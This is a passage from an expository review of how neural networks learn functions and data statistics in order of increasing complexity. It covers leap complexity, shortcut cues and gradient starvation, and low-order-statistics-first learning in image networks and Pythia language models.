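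When only a few bits matter, such networks do succeed. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on the parity of k unknown bits out of n. Accuracy stayed flat and then jumped after a number of steps that grew roughly as n raised to a multiple of k. Their analysis shows that SGD gradually strengthens the weights on the right bits during the flat period, rather than searching blindly, but this progress doesn't appear in the loss or the accuracy. The time of first success therefore marks when learning finished, which can be well after it began.

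### Leap complexity

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, turn this into a general measure called the *leap*. They consider targets that depend on a few unknown bits out of d independent bits, each +1 or −1. Every such target is a sum of products of bits. For a given order of the products, the worst step is the largest number of bits in any one product that have not appeared in earlier products. The leap of the target is the smallest worst step that any order can achieve.

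The main conjecture is that SGD takes about d^(L−1) steps to learn a target with leap L, with a minimum of about d. The table applies this to strings of 100 bits (d = 100), ignoring constants and logarithms. The letters z₁ to z₄ are the bits the target depends on.

| Target | New bits at each step | Leap | Steps when d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ (the first-bit rule) | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| z₁z₂z₃ (parity of three bits) | 3 | 3 | 10,000 |
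| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 100 |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ (parity of four bits) | 4 | 4 | 1,000,000 |
| z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 2, 2 | 2 | 100 |

The third target is a *staircase*. Its first term correlates with the single bit z₁, so the network finds z₁ quickly. Once some hidden units respond to z₁, only one bit of the product z₁z₂ is still unknown, and the network finds z₂ as easily as it found z₁. It then finds the third bit in the same way. An isolated parity has no lower-order terms to learn first, so the network has to align with all k bits at once from a weak signal. At the start, the gradient's correlation with a bit of a k-bit parity is of order d^(−(k−1)/2), which for d = 100 input bits is 0.01 when k is 3 and 0.001 when k is 4.

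This explains why parity has a short description but takes so long to learn. Description length measures how much information it takes to state which bits matter, while the leap is about how long it takes to find them by following gradients. When strings have 1,000 bits instead of seven, a program for three-bit parity grows by about 22 bits, because it has to pick out one of 166 million subsets instead of one of 35. The number of steps that SGD needs grows in proportion to d², which rises from about 50 to a million.

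Adding a term to a target can make it easier to learn. The staircase has a longer description than the three-bit parity, because it contains that parity plus two more terms, but SGD learns it 100 times faster when d is 100. Adding z₁z₂ to the four-bit parity cuts the estimated training time from a million steps to 100. If networks learned targets in order of description length, both comparisons would go the other way.

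Abbe and colleagues simulated a network with 300 hidden units learning a function of 100 bits. The function's four terms used nested sets of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, giving leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5. The network learned the terms one after another, with long plateaus between them, in roughly the number of steps the conjecture predicts for each.

The proof covers less than the conjecture. It applies to inputs drawn from a bell curve instead of bits, to a class of targets with nested terms, and to networks with one hidden layer. It also modifies SGD, training the two layers one after the other and limiting the size of the weights. Each step uses a new example, whereas in practice networks see the same examples many times. The conjecture itself excludes some special combinations of coefficients.

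### What decides which part comes first

The four theories agree that the network's function usually grows more complex over training. They differ on what determines the order in which the network learns the function's parts, and therefore on whether there would still be an order if all the parts were equally strong.

| Theory | Main assumptions | What counts as simple | What sets the order | Parts of equal strength |
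|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear networks | No nonlinear step, uncorrelated inputs, small starting weights | Low rank | Strength of each input–output correlation | Learned together |
| Spectral bias | Very wide network whose weights hardly move | Low frequency | Kernel eigenvalues, which depend on the network and the inputs | Low frequencies first |
| Saddle-to-saddle dynamics | Start near a manifold with few effective units | Few effective units | Correlation strengths, or differences in starting weights | Together in linear networks, in stages in simplified attention |
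| Leap complexity | Independent inputs, few of which matter | Few new inputs at each step | Correlation with the target, given the inputs already found | Terms that need fewer new inputs first |

Strength in the data alone determines learning order only in linear networks. A parity and a single bit can have the same coefficient in the target, and so be equally strong as whole patterns, but gradient descent will still learn the single bit first. In the leap theory, learning order depends on how strongly a pattern correlates with changes that the network can make from its present state. This correlation is zero or tiny for an isolated parity at the start, but it can become large later if learning another term has already made the network sensitive to some of the parity's bits.

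Berthier, Montanari and Zhou (2024), in *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks*, warn against treating these theories as versions of one explanation. In linear networks, the plateaus come from correlations between inputs and outputs, which theorists assume to be well separated, whereas in the kernel theory they come from eigenvalues that don't depend on the target. The theories also make different predictions for particular functions. Abbe and colleagues cite a proof that any kernel method needs on the order of d³ examples to learn a target with a three-bit product, even if the target also contains the lower steps of a staircase. Unlike a kernel method, a network that changes its hidden units can use those steps.

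Berthier and colleagues propose that when a target depends on one direction in the input, the network learns the best constant first, then the best straight line, then a quadratic curve, and so on by degree. They prove this only in some cases, and the order can fail when the target is missing one of the degrees. This fits the pattern in Abbe and colleagues' results, since a missing degree is like a missing step in a staircase.

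### Predictions made in advance, for a particular learner

These theories avoid the circularity of defining simplicity by learning time, so they meet the first of the four conditions. We can calculate singular values, eigenvalues and leaps from the data, the target and the network before training, so a training run could contradict the prediction. Basri and colleagues could have found that learning time grew as k instead of roughly k², and the plateaus in linear networks could have survived when the strengths were equal.

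The leap is a less independent measure of simplicity than frequency or rank, because Abbe and colleagues arrived at it by studying what SGD finds easy. It is defined only in terms of the target, so the predictions are not circular. But there is little reason to call a low-leap function simple except that SGD learns it quickly. A staircase has a lower leap than its last term alone but a longer formula, so "easy to find in small steps" would describe low-leap functions better than "simple".

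Every formula for predicting the learning order contains something about the learner, so the order is not a property of the function alone. The kernel eigenvalues depend on whether hidden units have bias terms, and the number of effective units depends on the kind of unit. Leap complexity assumes independent inputs, so it no longer applies once we add the parity itself as an extra input.

The choice of update rule can reverse the order. Muon, a recent alternative to SGD that developers have used to train large language models such as DeepSeek-V4, rescales each update to a weight matrix so that all the update's singular values are about equal. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares a simplified version of Muon with gradient descent in deep linear networks. The simplified version moves the weights of every component at the same speed, so a and b both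 grow in proportion to t, and their product u grows as t². A component of strength s is complete at a time proportional to √s. A component of strength 4 therefore takes twice as long as one of strength 1, and the network completes the weaker component first. The network's rank doesn't rise in steps either, because both components grow from the beginning.

Dragutinović and colleagues show that this can affect generalization. They gave a linear network seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, all expressing the same mapping from four numbers to four vectors, and trained it on 14 of the 49 pairings. With SGD, the network learned one component at a time, which led it to a shared solution of about rank 4 that also worked on the unseen pairings. With the simplified Muon, it fitted the training pairings equally well but memorized them separately and failed on the rest.

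Batch size can determine whether a network trained with Muon keeps the usual order and learns the strong component first. In *From Parallel to Sequential*, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) found that Muon learns components in parallel when each update uses the whole training set, but one after another when each update uses a small batch. Small batches make the gradient noisy. When the noise is large compared with the gradient, the average update becomes approximately proportional to the gradient, so training behaves like ordinary gradient descent.

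## Experiments that vary complexity, frequency and signal strength separately

We can rarely separate a pattern's complexity from its frequency and signal strength in natural data, because patterns that are simple by an a priori measure also tend to be common and to predict the label well. In text, this is partly because every copy of a longer phrase contains the shorter phrases within it, so "United States" occurs at least as often as "the United States". A network that learned phrases strictly in order of frequency would therefore tend to learn short ones before long ones, and would appear to prefer simplicity.

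Biderman and colleagues raise this doubt in their June 2026 position paper. They suggest that a bias toward common patterns might explain both the finding that networks learn low-frequency functions first and the finding that they learn simple statistics of the data, such as class averages, before more complex ones. They offer this idea in a single sentence and don't test it.

Researchers can test whether neural networks learn simple functions first by building data sets with several *cues*, properties of the input that help predict the label, such as an object's color. In most of these data sets, every example contains every cue, so the cues are equally frequent. Researchers set each cue's complexity and its *reliability*, the share of examples in which it points to the right label. Most of the studies measure which cue the trained network uses, not when the network learned it. Networks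 often, but not always, end up using the cue they learned first.

### Cues of different complexity

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, by Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, defines a cue's complexity as the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy using that cue alone. Each synthetic input is a list of numbers, usually 50, and each number is a cue. For a linear cue, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so one threshold separates them. For a five-slab cue, the two classes occupy five alternating bands, and separating them takes four pieces, while a seven-slab cue takes six.

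The main result, described in the section on circularity, was that networks ignored every cue but the simplest when all were perfectly reliable. This held even with 249 complex cues. However, comparing a linear cue with slabs doesn't isolate complexity, because the two can also differ in their linear correlation with the label. The linear cue has such a correlation, but a symmetric arrangement of five slabs has none because both classes have the same average. A network in its linear phase can use only cues that correlate linearly with the label.

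Another data set in the study removes that difference by combining one five-slab cue with many seven-slab cues, none of which has a linear signal. The networks still relied entirely on the five-slab cue. This is the best evidence in the study that the number of pieces matters in itself. However, the five-slab cue may correlate better with the simplest curved functions a network can compute early in training, which would explain the result under the leap theory.

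Shah and colleagues also prove a theorem about a network with one hidden layer, trained on inputs with one linear cue, one three-slab cue and many columns of noise. After a number of steps that doesn't grow with the number of inputs, the network classifies new examples almost perfectly. By then its weights on the linear cue are large, while its weights on the three-slab cue have hardly changed.

Image networks behaved the same way. Each image showed a handwritten digit above a photograph, with 0 paired with a car and 1 with a truck. Four standard networks reached 100 percent accuracy by relying only on the digit, and randomly replacing the photographs did not change their answers. One of these networks reached 95.4 percent when trained on the photographs alone, so it was able to learn from them.

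In the most demanding test, Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple, linear cue so that it could predict only 95 percent of labels, while every seven-slab cue predicted them all. The networks got about 95 percent of new examples right, and randomizing the linear cue reduced their accuracy to chance. The same networks learned the slabs and scored 100 percent when the linear cue was removed. With the linear cue present, they fitted 98 to 99.9 percent of the training examples, so they must have memorized many of the examples that the linear cue could not predict instead of learning the slabs.

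### Color, shape, size and texture

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, used cues that people would recognize. They trained networks on drawings of simple objects that varied in color, size, shape and orientation. During training, the four cues always agreed, so any one was enough to predict the label. They then tested the networks on objects whose cues matched different labels, such as one with the color of label 1 and the shape of label 2, to see which cue determined the answer.

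The fully connected network, the convolutional network and the transformer all relied mainly on color. When scored on color, they were almost always right. When scored on the other cues, the fully connected network and the transformer did no better than chance. The convolutional network also used size, shape and orientation a little, in that order. These preferences barely changed over ten random starts. When color was no longer a useful cue, the networks relied on size instead. On photographs of faces, all three relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, although these cues together didn't fully account for their answers.

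Scimeca and colleagues tested whether complexity explained the order by training convolutional networks of different widths to predict one cue at a time. For each cue, they recorded the smallest network that misclassified less than 1 percent of training examples.

| Cue | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Color | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

This order matches the convolutional network's preferences. Scimeca and colleagues present the counts as estimates of description length, but they also depend on training. Three hidden units can compute the parity of three bits, yet gradient descent may not find that solution in so small a network, and the method would then overestimate parity's complexity. The ranking shows that the cues that are hard for a small network to learn on their own are also the ones a larger network leaves unused when cues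 compete. It is therefore relative to a learner rather than a priori.

Their explanation is that solutions based on simple cues take up more of the space of possible weights. They took networks that used one cue, shifted the weights by various amounts and retrained them on data in which all cues agreed. Networks that used color went back to color even after large shifts, while networks that used orientation switched cues after smaller ones. By this test the order was color, shape, size, orientation, with shape and size swapped from the earlier order. The result broadly supports the explanation, but it concerns how many solutions exist near a given one, not the order in which a network learns cues from scratch.

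Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that when two cues predict the label equally well, trained networks better represent the cue that was easier to recover before training. They trained a linear classifier to recover an image's color, shape or texture from the upper-layer activity of a network with random weights. Color was the easiest to recover, then shape, then texture. When they trained networks on images in which two of these cues both predicted the label perfectly, the networks represented color better than shape and shape better than texture. In some layers, the less well represented cue became harder to recover than it was before training.

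They also varied how often a second cue agreed with a perfectly reliable one. At most levels of agreement, the second cue was no easier to recover from the trained network than from the untrained one, and it was often harder. It became slightly easier to recover only when the two cues agreed in about 90 percent of images.

In a separate experiment with 32-bit strings, Hermann and Lampinen set reliability against complexity. The easy cue came from a weighted sum of half the bits. The hard cue came from the other half and required an exclusive-or, which is the parity of two bits. The hard cue was always 90 percent reliable, while the easy cue's reliability ranged from 50 to 100 percent. If the two cues' errors are independent, the best strategy is to follow the hard cue whenever it is more reliable.

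The networks relied on the hard cue when the easy one was nearly useless, so 256 training examples were enough to learn the hard cue. But they already relied more on the easy cue when it was 80 percent reliable. In this setting, ease of learning therefore made up for a gap in reliability of at least ten percentage points. Both complexity and reliability affected which cue the networks relied on.

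### Cues of equal complexity

A network can prefer one cue to another even when both are equally simple. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's reliability, or *predictivity*, from its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract it. The paper defines a shortcut as a cue that is more available but less reliable than another. Image backgrounds are a common example, since a network may recognize a duck by the water around it.

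In their main experiments, each example has a hidden shortcut value and a hidden core value, both drawn from bell curves. The sign of the core value matches the label 90 percent of the time, and the sign of the shortcut value matches it 50 to 90 percent of the time. The researchers multiply each value by an amplification factor, place it along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional input space, and add the two resulting vectors. A single weighted sum can recover either value, so the two cues are equally simple and differ only in reliability and amplification.

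Amplification doesn't change the predictions of the statistically best classifier. In these experiments, the shortcut is 85 percent reliable and has a correlation of 0.6 with the core value within each class. The best classifier therefore gives the core value about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut. It is right 90.7 percent of the time, only slightly more often than the 90 percent achieved with the core value alone.

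The networks didn't follow this rule. When both cues were 90 percent reliable, they relied more on the amplified one, and with enough amplification they relied on the shortcut even when the shortcut was the less reliable cue. With the shortcut amplified 64 times as much as the core value, the bias toward the shortcut increased with the number of layers. It was stronger in networks with ReLU or tanh units than in purely linear ones, which stayed close to the best classifier.

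A theorem for very wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs explains the direction of the bias. Let a be a cue's amplification and μ the distance of its class averages from zero, which rises with reliability. The network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product aμ. If the shortcut is 85 percent reliable (μ = 1.04) and the core cue 90 percent (μ = 1.28), the network should favor the shortcut once the shortcut's amplification is more than 1.24 times the core cue's. The theorem doesn't give the size of the bias, because its proof approximates the kernel and assumes that each class varies little, and because the two sensitivities differ only from the ninth derivative onward.

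If we write the labels as +1 and −1, the product aμ is also the average of the amplified cue times the label. This average is the input–output correlation that sets the pace of learning in deep linear networks. Signal strength in the solvable models therefore combines reliability with amplification, and experiments that equalize only the reliability of cues do not fully control it. Color may have won in the drawings partly because it changes the value of every pixel in the object, whereas orientation changes only where the pixels are.

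The linear case also shows why the cues a trained model uses can be a poor guide to the order in which it learned them. Amplifying an input speeds up learning from it in a linear model too. But when the cues are noisy, the model has a single best set of weights, and rescaling an input doesn't change the function those weights compute. With enough training, the model therefore uses both cues properly, even if it learned the amplified one long before the other.

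The same effect appeared in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colors each predicted the label, and a standard image network relied more on the shape that covered more pixels. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network relied more on the circle even though it was the less reliable cue. They also used photographs of birds against land or water, where the bird was a 99 percent reliable cue. As the background became more reliable, the networks made many more mistakes on birds in front of the wrong background, far exceeding the number the best classifier would make. Enlarging the birds or removing patches or color from the background reduced these mistakes.

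Researchers can separate availability from reliability more easily when they set both in advance than when they have to measure availability. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the true label, so availability measured in natural data isn't independent of signal strength. In the bird photographs, the paper's measure can also miss a shortcut that the network learns later than another one.

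### How a strong cue holds back a weak one

*Gradient starvation* links the order in which a network learns cues to the cues it ends up using. With cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for classifiers, each example contributes less to the updates as the network becomes more confident of the right answer. Once one cue makes the network confident, the examples containing it contribute little to learning any other cue.

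A linear classifier with two perfectly reliable cues, one three times as large as the other, shows the effect. The classifier's score for the correct answer, m, starts at 0. Each example's gradient is scaled by 1/(1 + e^m), which falls from 0.5 toward 0 as m rises. The table gives each cue's contribution to m when training runs in continuous time with a learning rate of 1.

| Time | Weak cue, trained alone | Strong cue, trained together | Weak cue, trained together |
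|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 1.96 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 4.11 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 6.21 | 0.69 |

The weak cue is learned at the same initial speed with or without the strong cue. Its contribution to the score reaches 0.5 at time 1.15 when it is alone, but not until time 15.2 when the strong cue is also present. The weak cue is no more complex and no less reliable than the strong cue, which is learned faster only because it is larger.

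*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the effect of differences in frequency. In its simplified model, one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some of them. The network learns the rarer feature more slowly because fewer examples contain it and because those examples produce smaller gradients once the network has learned the common feature. If the common feature already contributes 3 to the score, the gradient from each example has magnitude 0.047 instead of 0.5. If one example in ten contains the rare feature, the average gradient on its weight is 0.0047, about a hundredth of the initial gradient on the common feature's weight.

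Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extend the analysis to very wide networks. They break the network's behavior into features of different strengths, which can be calculated from the data and the untrained network. They prove that when two features overlap on the same examples, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. As Hermann and colleagues point out, this measure of strength combines reliability with availability, so we can't tell from the theorem which of the two matters more.

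In a small example, a network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, it learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the classes were moved slightly apart, so that a straight line just fitted between them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to many points.

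Pezeshki and colleagues also proposed a remedy, a penalty on large outputs that limits the network's confidence. They tested it on digits colored red or green, where color predicted 80 to 90 percent of training labels but only 10 percent of test labels. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape could predict at most 75 percent of them. Ordinary training gave 23.7 percent accuracy on the test images, and the penalty raised it to 68.4 percent. Networks trained on gray digits reached 73.0 percent. The penalized network still learned color, but its predictions from color were less confident, so shape could override them.

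This experiment is good evidence that an early cue suppresses later ones, but it can't separate the effect of complexity from that of signal strength, since color was both the simpler and the more reliable cue in training. The researchers also tuned the settings of every method on the test images, which biases the accuracy figures upward.

Frequency also matters in natural photographs. In a collection of 162,000 celebrity faces, blond men made up 0.85 percent of the training images. An ordinary network trained to tell blond from dark hair was right on 94.6 percent of test images overall, but on only 40.4 percent of the group it classified least accurately. A version of the penalty raised the worst group's accuracy to 83.2 percent and lowered overall accuracy to 91.6 percent.

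### Changing the optimizer

The update rule can change learning order, so the order doesn't reflect only the complexity of the cues. In the deep linear networks analyzed earlier, a simplified Muon finishes learning weak components before strong ones. Adam has a milder effect. In the example with two cues, the gradient for the strong cue's weight is always three times that for the weak cue's. Adam's separate step sizes cancel that factor, so both weights change by the same amount. The strong cue's input is still three times as large, so it supplies 75 percent of the score, compared with 90 percent under gradient descent.

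Adam can equalize cues only if each cue has its own weight. Shah and colleagues rotate their synthetic inputs at random, and Hermann and colleagues place cues along random directions, so each weight carries a mixture of cues and Adam has less to equalize. That may be why the choice among common optimizers made little difference in these studies. Shah and colleagues report that networks still relied on the simplest cue after a change of optimizer. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay didn't get SGD to use the perfectly reliable slabs instead of the noisy linear cue. Pezeshki and colleagues found that Adam didn't bring back the curved boundary in the plane example, and neither did longer training or several standard precautions against overfitting.

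Scimeca and colleagues also used different optimizers for the networks that preferred color in the drawings, training the fully connected and convolutional networks with Adam and the transformer with SGD. The comparison is loose because the designs differed as well. Switching between SGD and Adam seems to affect the size of the favored cue's lead more than which cue is favored. The Muon result suggests that this may not hold for every optimizer, but it concerns components of different strength in a linear network, not cues of different complexity.

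### Frequency against complexity

The experiments contradict the strictest version of the frequency explanation, which holds that networks prefer only common patterns. Color, shape and orientation were present in every drawing and predicted the label equally often, yet the networks chose color. Color could be called more common in another sense, because it appears in every pixel of the object. But then what counts as frequent depends on what the network can detect, and "frequent" risks meaning "quickly learned", the same circularity that threatens "simple". This argument also fails for the five-slab and seven-slab cues, each of which is a single number that appears once in every example.

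The strictest version of the simplicity explanation fails as well, because amplification determined which cue won when the cues were equally complex. The weaker claim that frequency contributes to the order observed in natural data remains plausible, since nobody equalizes frequency there. None of these studies varied frequency and complexity in the same experiment, so they don't show how much more common a complex cue would have to be than a simple one to reverse the order. The table lists what each study varied and which cue won.

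| Experiment | Held equal | Varied | Measured | Winning cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, five slabs or seven | Frequency, reliability, lack of linear signal | Number of linear pieces | Final use | Fewest pieces |
| Shah and colleagues, noisy linear cue | Frequency | Pieces and reliability | Final use | Fewest pieces, though less reliable |
| Scimeca and colleagues, drawings | Frequency, reliability | Kind of cue | Final use | Color, which the smallest network could learn |
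| Hermann and Lampinen, images | Frequency, reliability | Kind of cue | Ease of recovery after training | The cue easiest to recover before training |
| Hermann and Lampinen, bits | Frequency, hard cue's reliability | Easy cue's reliability | Final use | Hard cue at first, easy cue from 80 percent or below |
| Hermann and colleagues | Frequency, complexity | Amplification and reliability | Final use | The amplified cue, in nonlinear networks |
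| *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* | Class | Frequency | Learning speed | The more frequent feature |
| Pezeshki and colleagues, theorem | Weaker feature's strength | Stronger feature's strength | Final response | The stronger feature |

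## Images and text: low-order statistics before higher-order ones

In the experiments with artificial cues, researchers had to decide how complex each cue was. For natural images and text, they can rank statistics by *order*, the number of input values multiplied together before averaging. In photographs, the average brightness of one pixel is a first-order statistic. The *covariance* of two pixels, which measures whether they tend to be bright together, is a second-order statistic because it averages a product of two values.

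Part of a high-order average follows from the lower-order ones. Statisticians subtract that part and call the remainder a *cumulant*. In Gaussian (bell-shaped) data, all cumulants above the second order are zero, so the means and covariances determine the whole distribution.

The two rules on seven-bit strings separate their classes at different orders. We again write the bits as +1 and −1. If we sort all the strings by the first-bit rule, the first bit averages −1 in one class and +1 in the other, so the classes differ at first order. If we sort them by parity instead, every bit and every product of two bits averages 0 in both classes. The classes first differ at third order, where the product of the first three bits averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other.

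Anyone can work out these orders without training a network. Mixing the inputs linearly or rescaling them also leaves the ranking unchanged, because a product of two weighted sums expands into products of at most two inputs. A nonlinear change of encoding, such as adding the eighth input that made parity linear, can alter the ranking.

The *distributional simplicity bias* is the claim that networks rely first on the low-order statistics of their training data and only later on higher-order ones. It concerns which features of the data influence the network, whereas earlier sections discussed claims about how complex the network's function is.

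### A single unit that learns in stages

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, proposed that networks learn low-order statistics before higher-order ones, and analyzed this bias in a network with one unit. The first two inputs are the coordinates of a point in one of two rectangles, depending on the class, and the rest are noise. A straight line can separate the rectangles perfectly.

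Each weight's update depends on the product of its input and a function of the unit's weighted sum, averaged over the data. Refinetti and colleagues expand this function in powers of the weighted sum, so each further term multiplies in one more input. With only the first term, the weights point along the difference between the two class means. With the second term included, training converges to Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method that also uses the covariances within each class. The third term adds no new information. The fourth introduces a fourth-order cumulant and turns the decision boundary toward the perfect one.

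An example with two inputs shows what covariances contribute. Suppose that the inputs are Gaussian and independent within each class, that both average +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and that the first has a standard deviation of 2 and the second of 0.5. A unit that uses only the means weights the inputs equally and gets 83 percent of examples right. The linear discriminant divides each mean difference by that input's variance, so it gives the second input 16 times the weight of the first and gets 98 percent right.

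Refinetti and colleagues checked the stages by training three copies of the unit on different data and testing them all on the rectangles. One trained on the rectangles, one on Gaussian clouds that matched the rectangles' means, and one on Gaussian clouds that matched both their means and covariances. All three were equally accurate at first. The copy trained on matching means alone fell behind first, then the copy trained on matching means and covariances. Only the copy trained on the rectangles eventually made no errors.

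The unit's boundary stayed a straight line throughout, so its function never became more complex as measured by the number of linear pieces, even though it came to depend on higher-order features of the data. Refinetti and colleagues therefore say that neither kind of simplicity bias directly implies the other.

### Image networks and stand-ins for the data

The calculation doesn't extend easily to deeper networks, but the experiment with substitute data does. Refinetti and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and on three artificial substitutes for it, starting from the same weights each time. They then tested each network on real CIFAR-10 images.

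| Training data | What it keeps of CIFAR-10 | Steps for which test accuracy matched training on real images |
|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian cloud per class | Means and covariances | About 50 |
| Images from ten generative networks, one per class | Roughly the same means and covariances, plus some higher-order structure | About 1,000 |
| cifar5m, images from a larger generative model | More realistic higher-order structure | About 2,000 |

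With batches of 128 images, one epoch takes about 391 steps, so the Gaussian clouds were an adequate substitute for only an eighth of the first epoch. A fully connected network, two other convolutional networks and an image transformer showed the same pattern. Refinetti and colleagues also tested a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet, because random, independent starting weights might by themselves favor low-order statistics, since sums of many independent terms tend to look Gaussian. The pretrained network, whose weights were large and strongly correlated, learned faster but in the same order.

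Only the Gaussian row isolates a definite order. No distribution can match the third-order cumulants of CIFAR-10 and have no higher-order ones, because a distribution's nonzero cumulants either stop at the first or second order or never stop. Refinetti and colleagues therefore ranked the other two stand-ins by realism, using the sharpness of the images and the final accuracy of the network trained on each. The second criterion depends on training, which weakens the claim that the whole ranking was fixed in advance. The third-order cumulants also probably differ between the stand-ins, so if the network used them in full, the curves should have separated sooner than they did. Refinetti and colleagues suggest that only part of each cumulant matters at that stage.

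### Changing the statistics of test images

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the design by training networks on real images and testing them throughout training on images with altered statistics. They set two criteria for saying that a network uses statistics up to a given order. Giving images of one class the statistics of another class up to that order should make the network assign them to the other class, and removing all higher-order information should not harm its accuracy.

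For the first criterion they used *optimal transport*, which turns one distribution into another while moving the data as little as possible. For a single Gaussian pixel, this means subtracting the old mean, multiplying by the ratio of the new standard deviation to the old, and adding the new mean. If the pixel has mean 100 and standard deviation 20 in airplane photographs, and 150 and 40 in bird photographs, a value of 110 becomes 150 + 2 × (110 − 100) = 170. For whole images, covariance matrices replace the standard deviations. A simpler edit adjusts each pixel separately. It gave a photograph of a Pekinese dog the pixel values of goldfish pictures, and the result was still plainly a dog, with reddish fur.

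Belrose and colleagues trained modern convolutional networks and image transformers for 65,536 steps. They edited CIFAR-10 images toward a different class and measured how often the networks assigned that class. If the edits had no effect, the networks would recognize the original class and score well below the 10 percent expected from guessing. All the networks scored substantially above 10 percent for part of training. One convolutional design scored more than 40 percent on images with edited means and covariances after 1,024 training steps.

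To test the second criterion, they generated *maximum-entropy* images, which are as random as possible given the chosen statistics. Drawing each pixel independently preserves almost nothing beyond the first order, and drawing from a Gaussian preserves the first two. To a person, the Gaussian versions of CIFAR-10 classes look nothing like airplanes or cats. Accuracy on the first-order images peaked earlier and lower than accuracy on the second-order ones. On some data sets, early networks classified the independent-pixel images more accurately than real ones. Later in training, accuracy on the generated images dropped, often below chance, so the loss on them first fell and then rose. The drop in accuracy was slight for MNIST, probably because means and covariances are enough to generate recognizable digits.

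These tests are stronger evidence than a comparison of mistakes, because they change the statistic and show that the network's answer changes with it. But they don't separate order from signal strength. Belrose and colleagues explain the bias by writing the average loss as a sum of terms, one for each moment of the data. A term of order k is divided by about k factorial, and for pixel values between 0 and 1 the moments don't grow with k. Low-order terms then account for most of the loss at the start, and Belrose and colleagues argue that gradient descent acts on those terms first. This is an intuition, since it assumes that the network's derivatives are well behaved. If it is right, networks learn low-order statistics first because those have a larger effect on the loss, and the order might reverse on a data set with weak first-order and strong third-order differences, which neither study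 tried.

### From pixels to words

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive tokens. An n-gram model predicts each token from the n − 1 before it, using counts from a body of text. A *unigram* model therefore uses only how often each token appears overall, and a *bigram* model uses the previous token.

Belrose and colleagues proved that n-gram frequencies are the moments of text when each position in a sequence is represented by a list of zeros with a single 1 marking its token. For example, the product of the entry for "the" in the first position and the entry for "dog" in the second is 1 if the sequence begins "the dog" and 0 otherwise. The average of this product is the frequency of that pair, a second-order statistic. The theorem also covers n-grams with gaps, such as "the" and "dog" with any word between them.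 Language models turn each token into a list of numbers before processing it. If two bodies of text have the same n-gram frequencies up to some order, they also have the same moments up to that order after this step, whatever numbers the model uses.

Belrose and colleagues tested this idea on Pythia, EleutherAI's family of transformer language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They generated random text from unigram and bigram models of Pythia's training data and measured the loss on it at each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training). The loss on unigram text reached its low point before the loss on bigram text did. Both low points fell between steps 64 and 256, and both losses then rose until about step 1,024.

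A language with two equally common words shows why the loss on random text rises again. In real text, each word follows the other 90 percent of the time. Random unigram text has the same word frequencies but lacks this tendency to alternate.

| What the model has learned | Loss on real text, bits per word | Loss on random unigram text |
|---|---|---|
| How common each word is | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Which word follows which | 0.47 | 1.74 |

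Learning pair statistics improves the model's predictions on real text but makes it overconfident on text that lacks them. The rise therefore shows that the model had begun to use pairs, and the low point shows how well it had matched single-word frequencies.

The losses fell again after step 1,024. Belrose and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, in which a model picks up regularities from its input text. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the loss on bigram text began to fall from one position to the next within a sequence after step 8,000, as expected if the model was learning in context. The smallest models eventually got worse on the random text again. The loss on text from three- and four-token models never rose, so the evidence for separate stages is clear only for single tokens and pairs.

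### Interactions among many tokens

Counting longer runs soon becomes impractical because the number of possible runs grows exponentially with their length. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, avoided counting by training networks that can represent only interactions up to a set order. A third-order interaction is an effect of three tokens together that their pairs don't account for, and the tokens needn't be adjacent.

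The networks are simplified transformers in which the attention weights, which control how much each position draws on the others, don't depend on the text. A network with one such layer predicts a hidden token by adding up separate contributions from the other tokens, so it captures only interactions between pairs of tokens. Deeper networks square the output between layers, which multiplies contributions together. Two layers therefore capture interactions among three tokens (the hidden one and two visible ones), and n layers capture interactions among up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 tokens.

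On artificial sequences with interactions among four tokens, the loss of a three-layer network fell in steps. It leveled off at the lowest loss possible using only pairwise interactions, then at the lowest possible using interactions among up to three tokens, before reaching the full solution. The last layer's weights changed first, then the middle layer's, then the first layer's. Rende and colleagues analyzed a simplified two-layer version that starts with all its weights at zero. The first layer's update is then exactly zero, while the last layer can start learning pairs at once.

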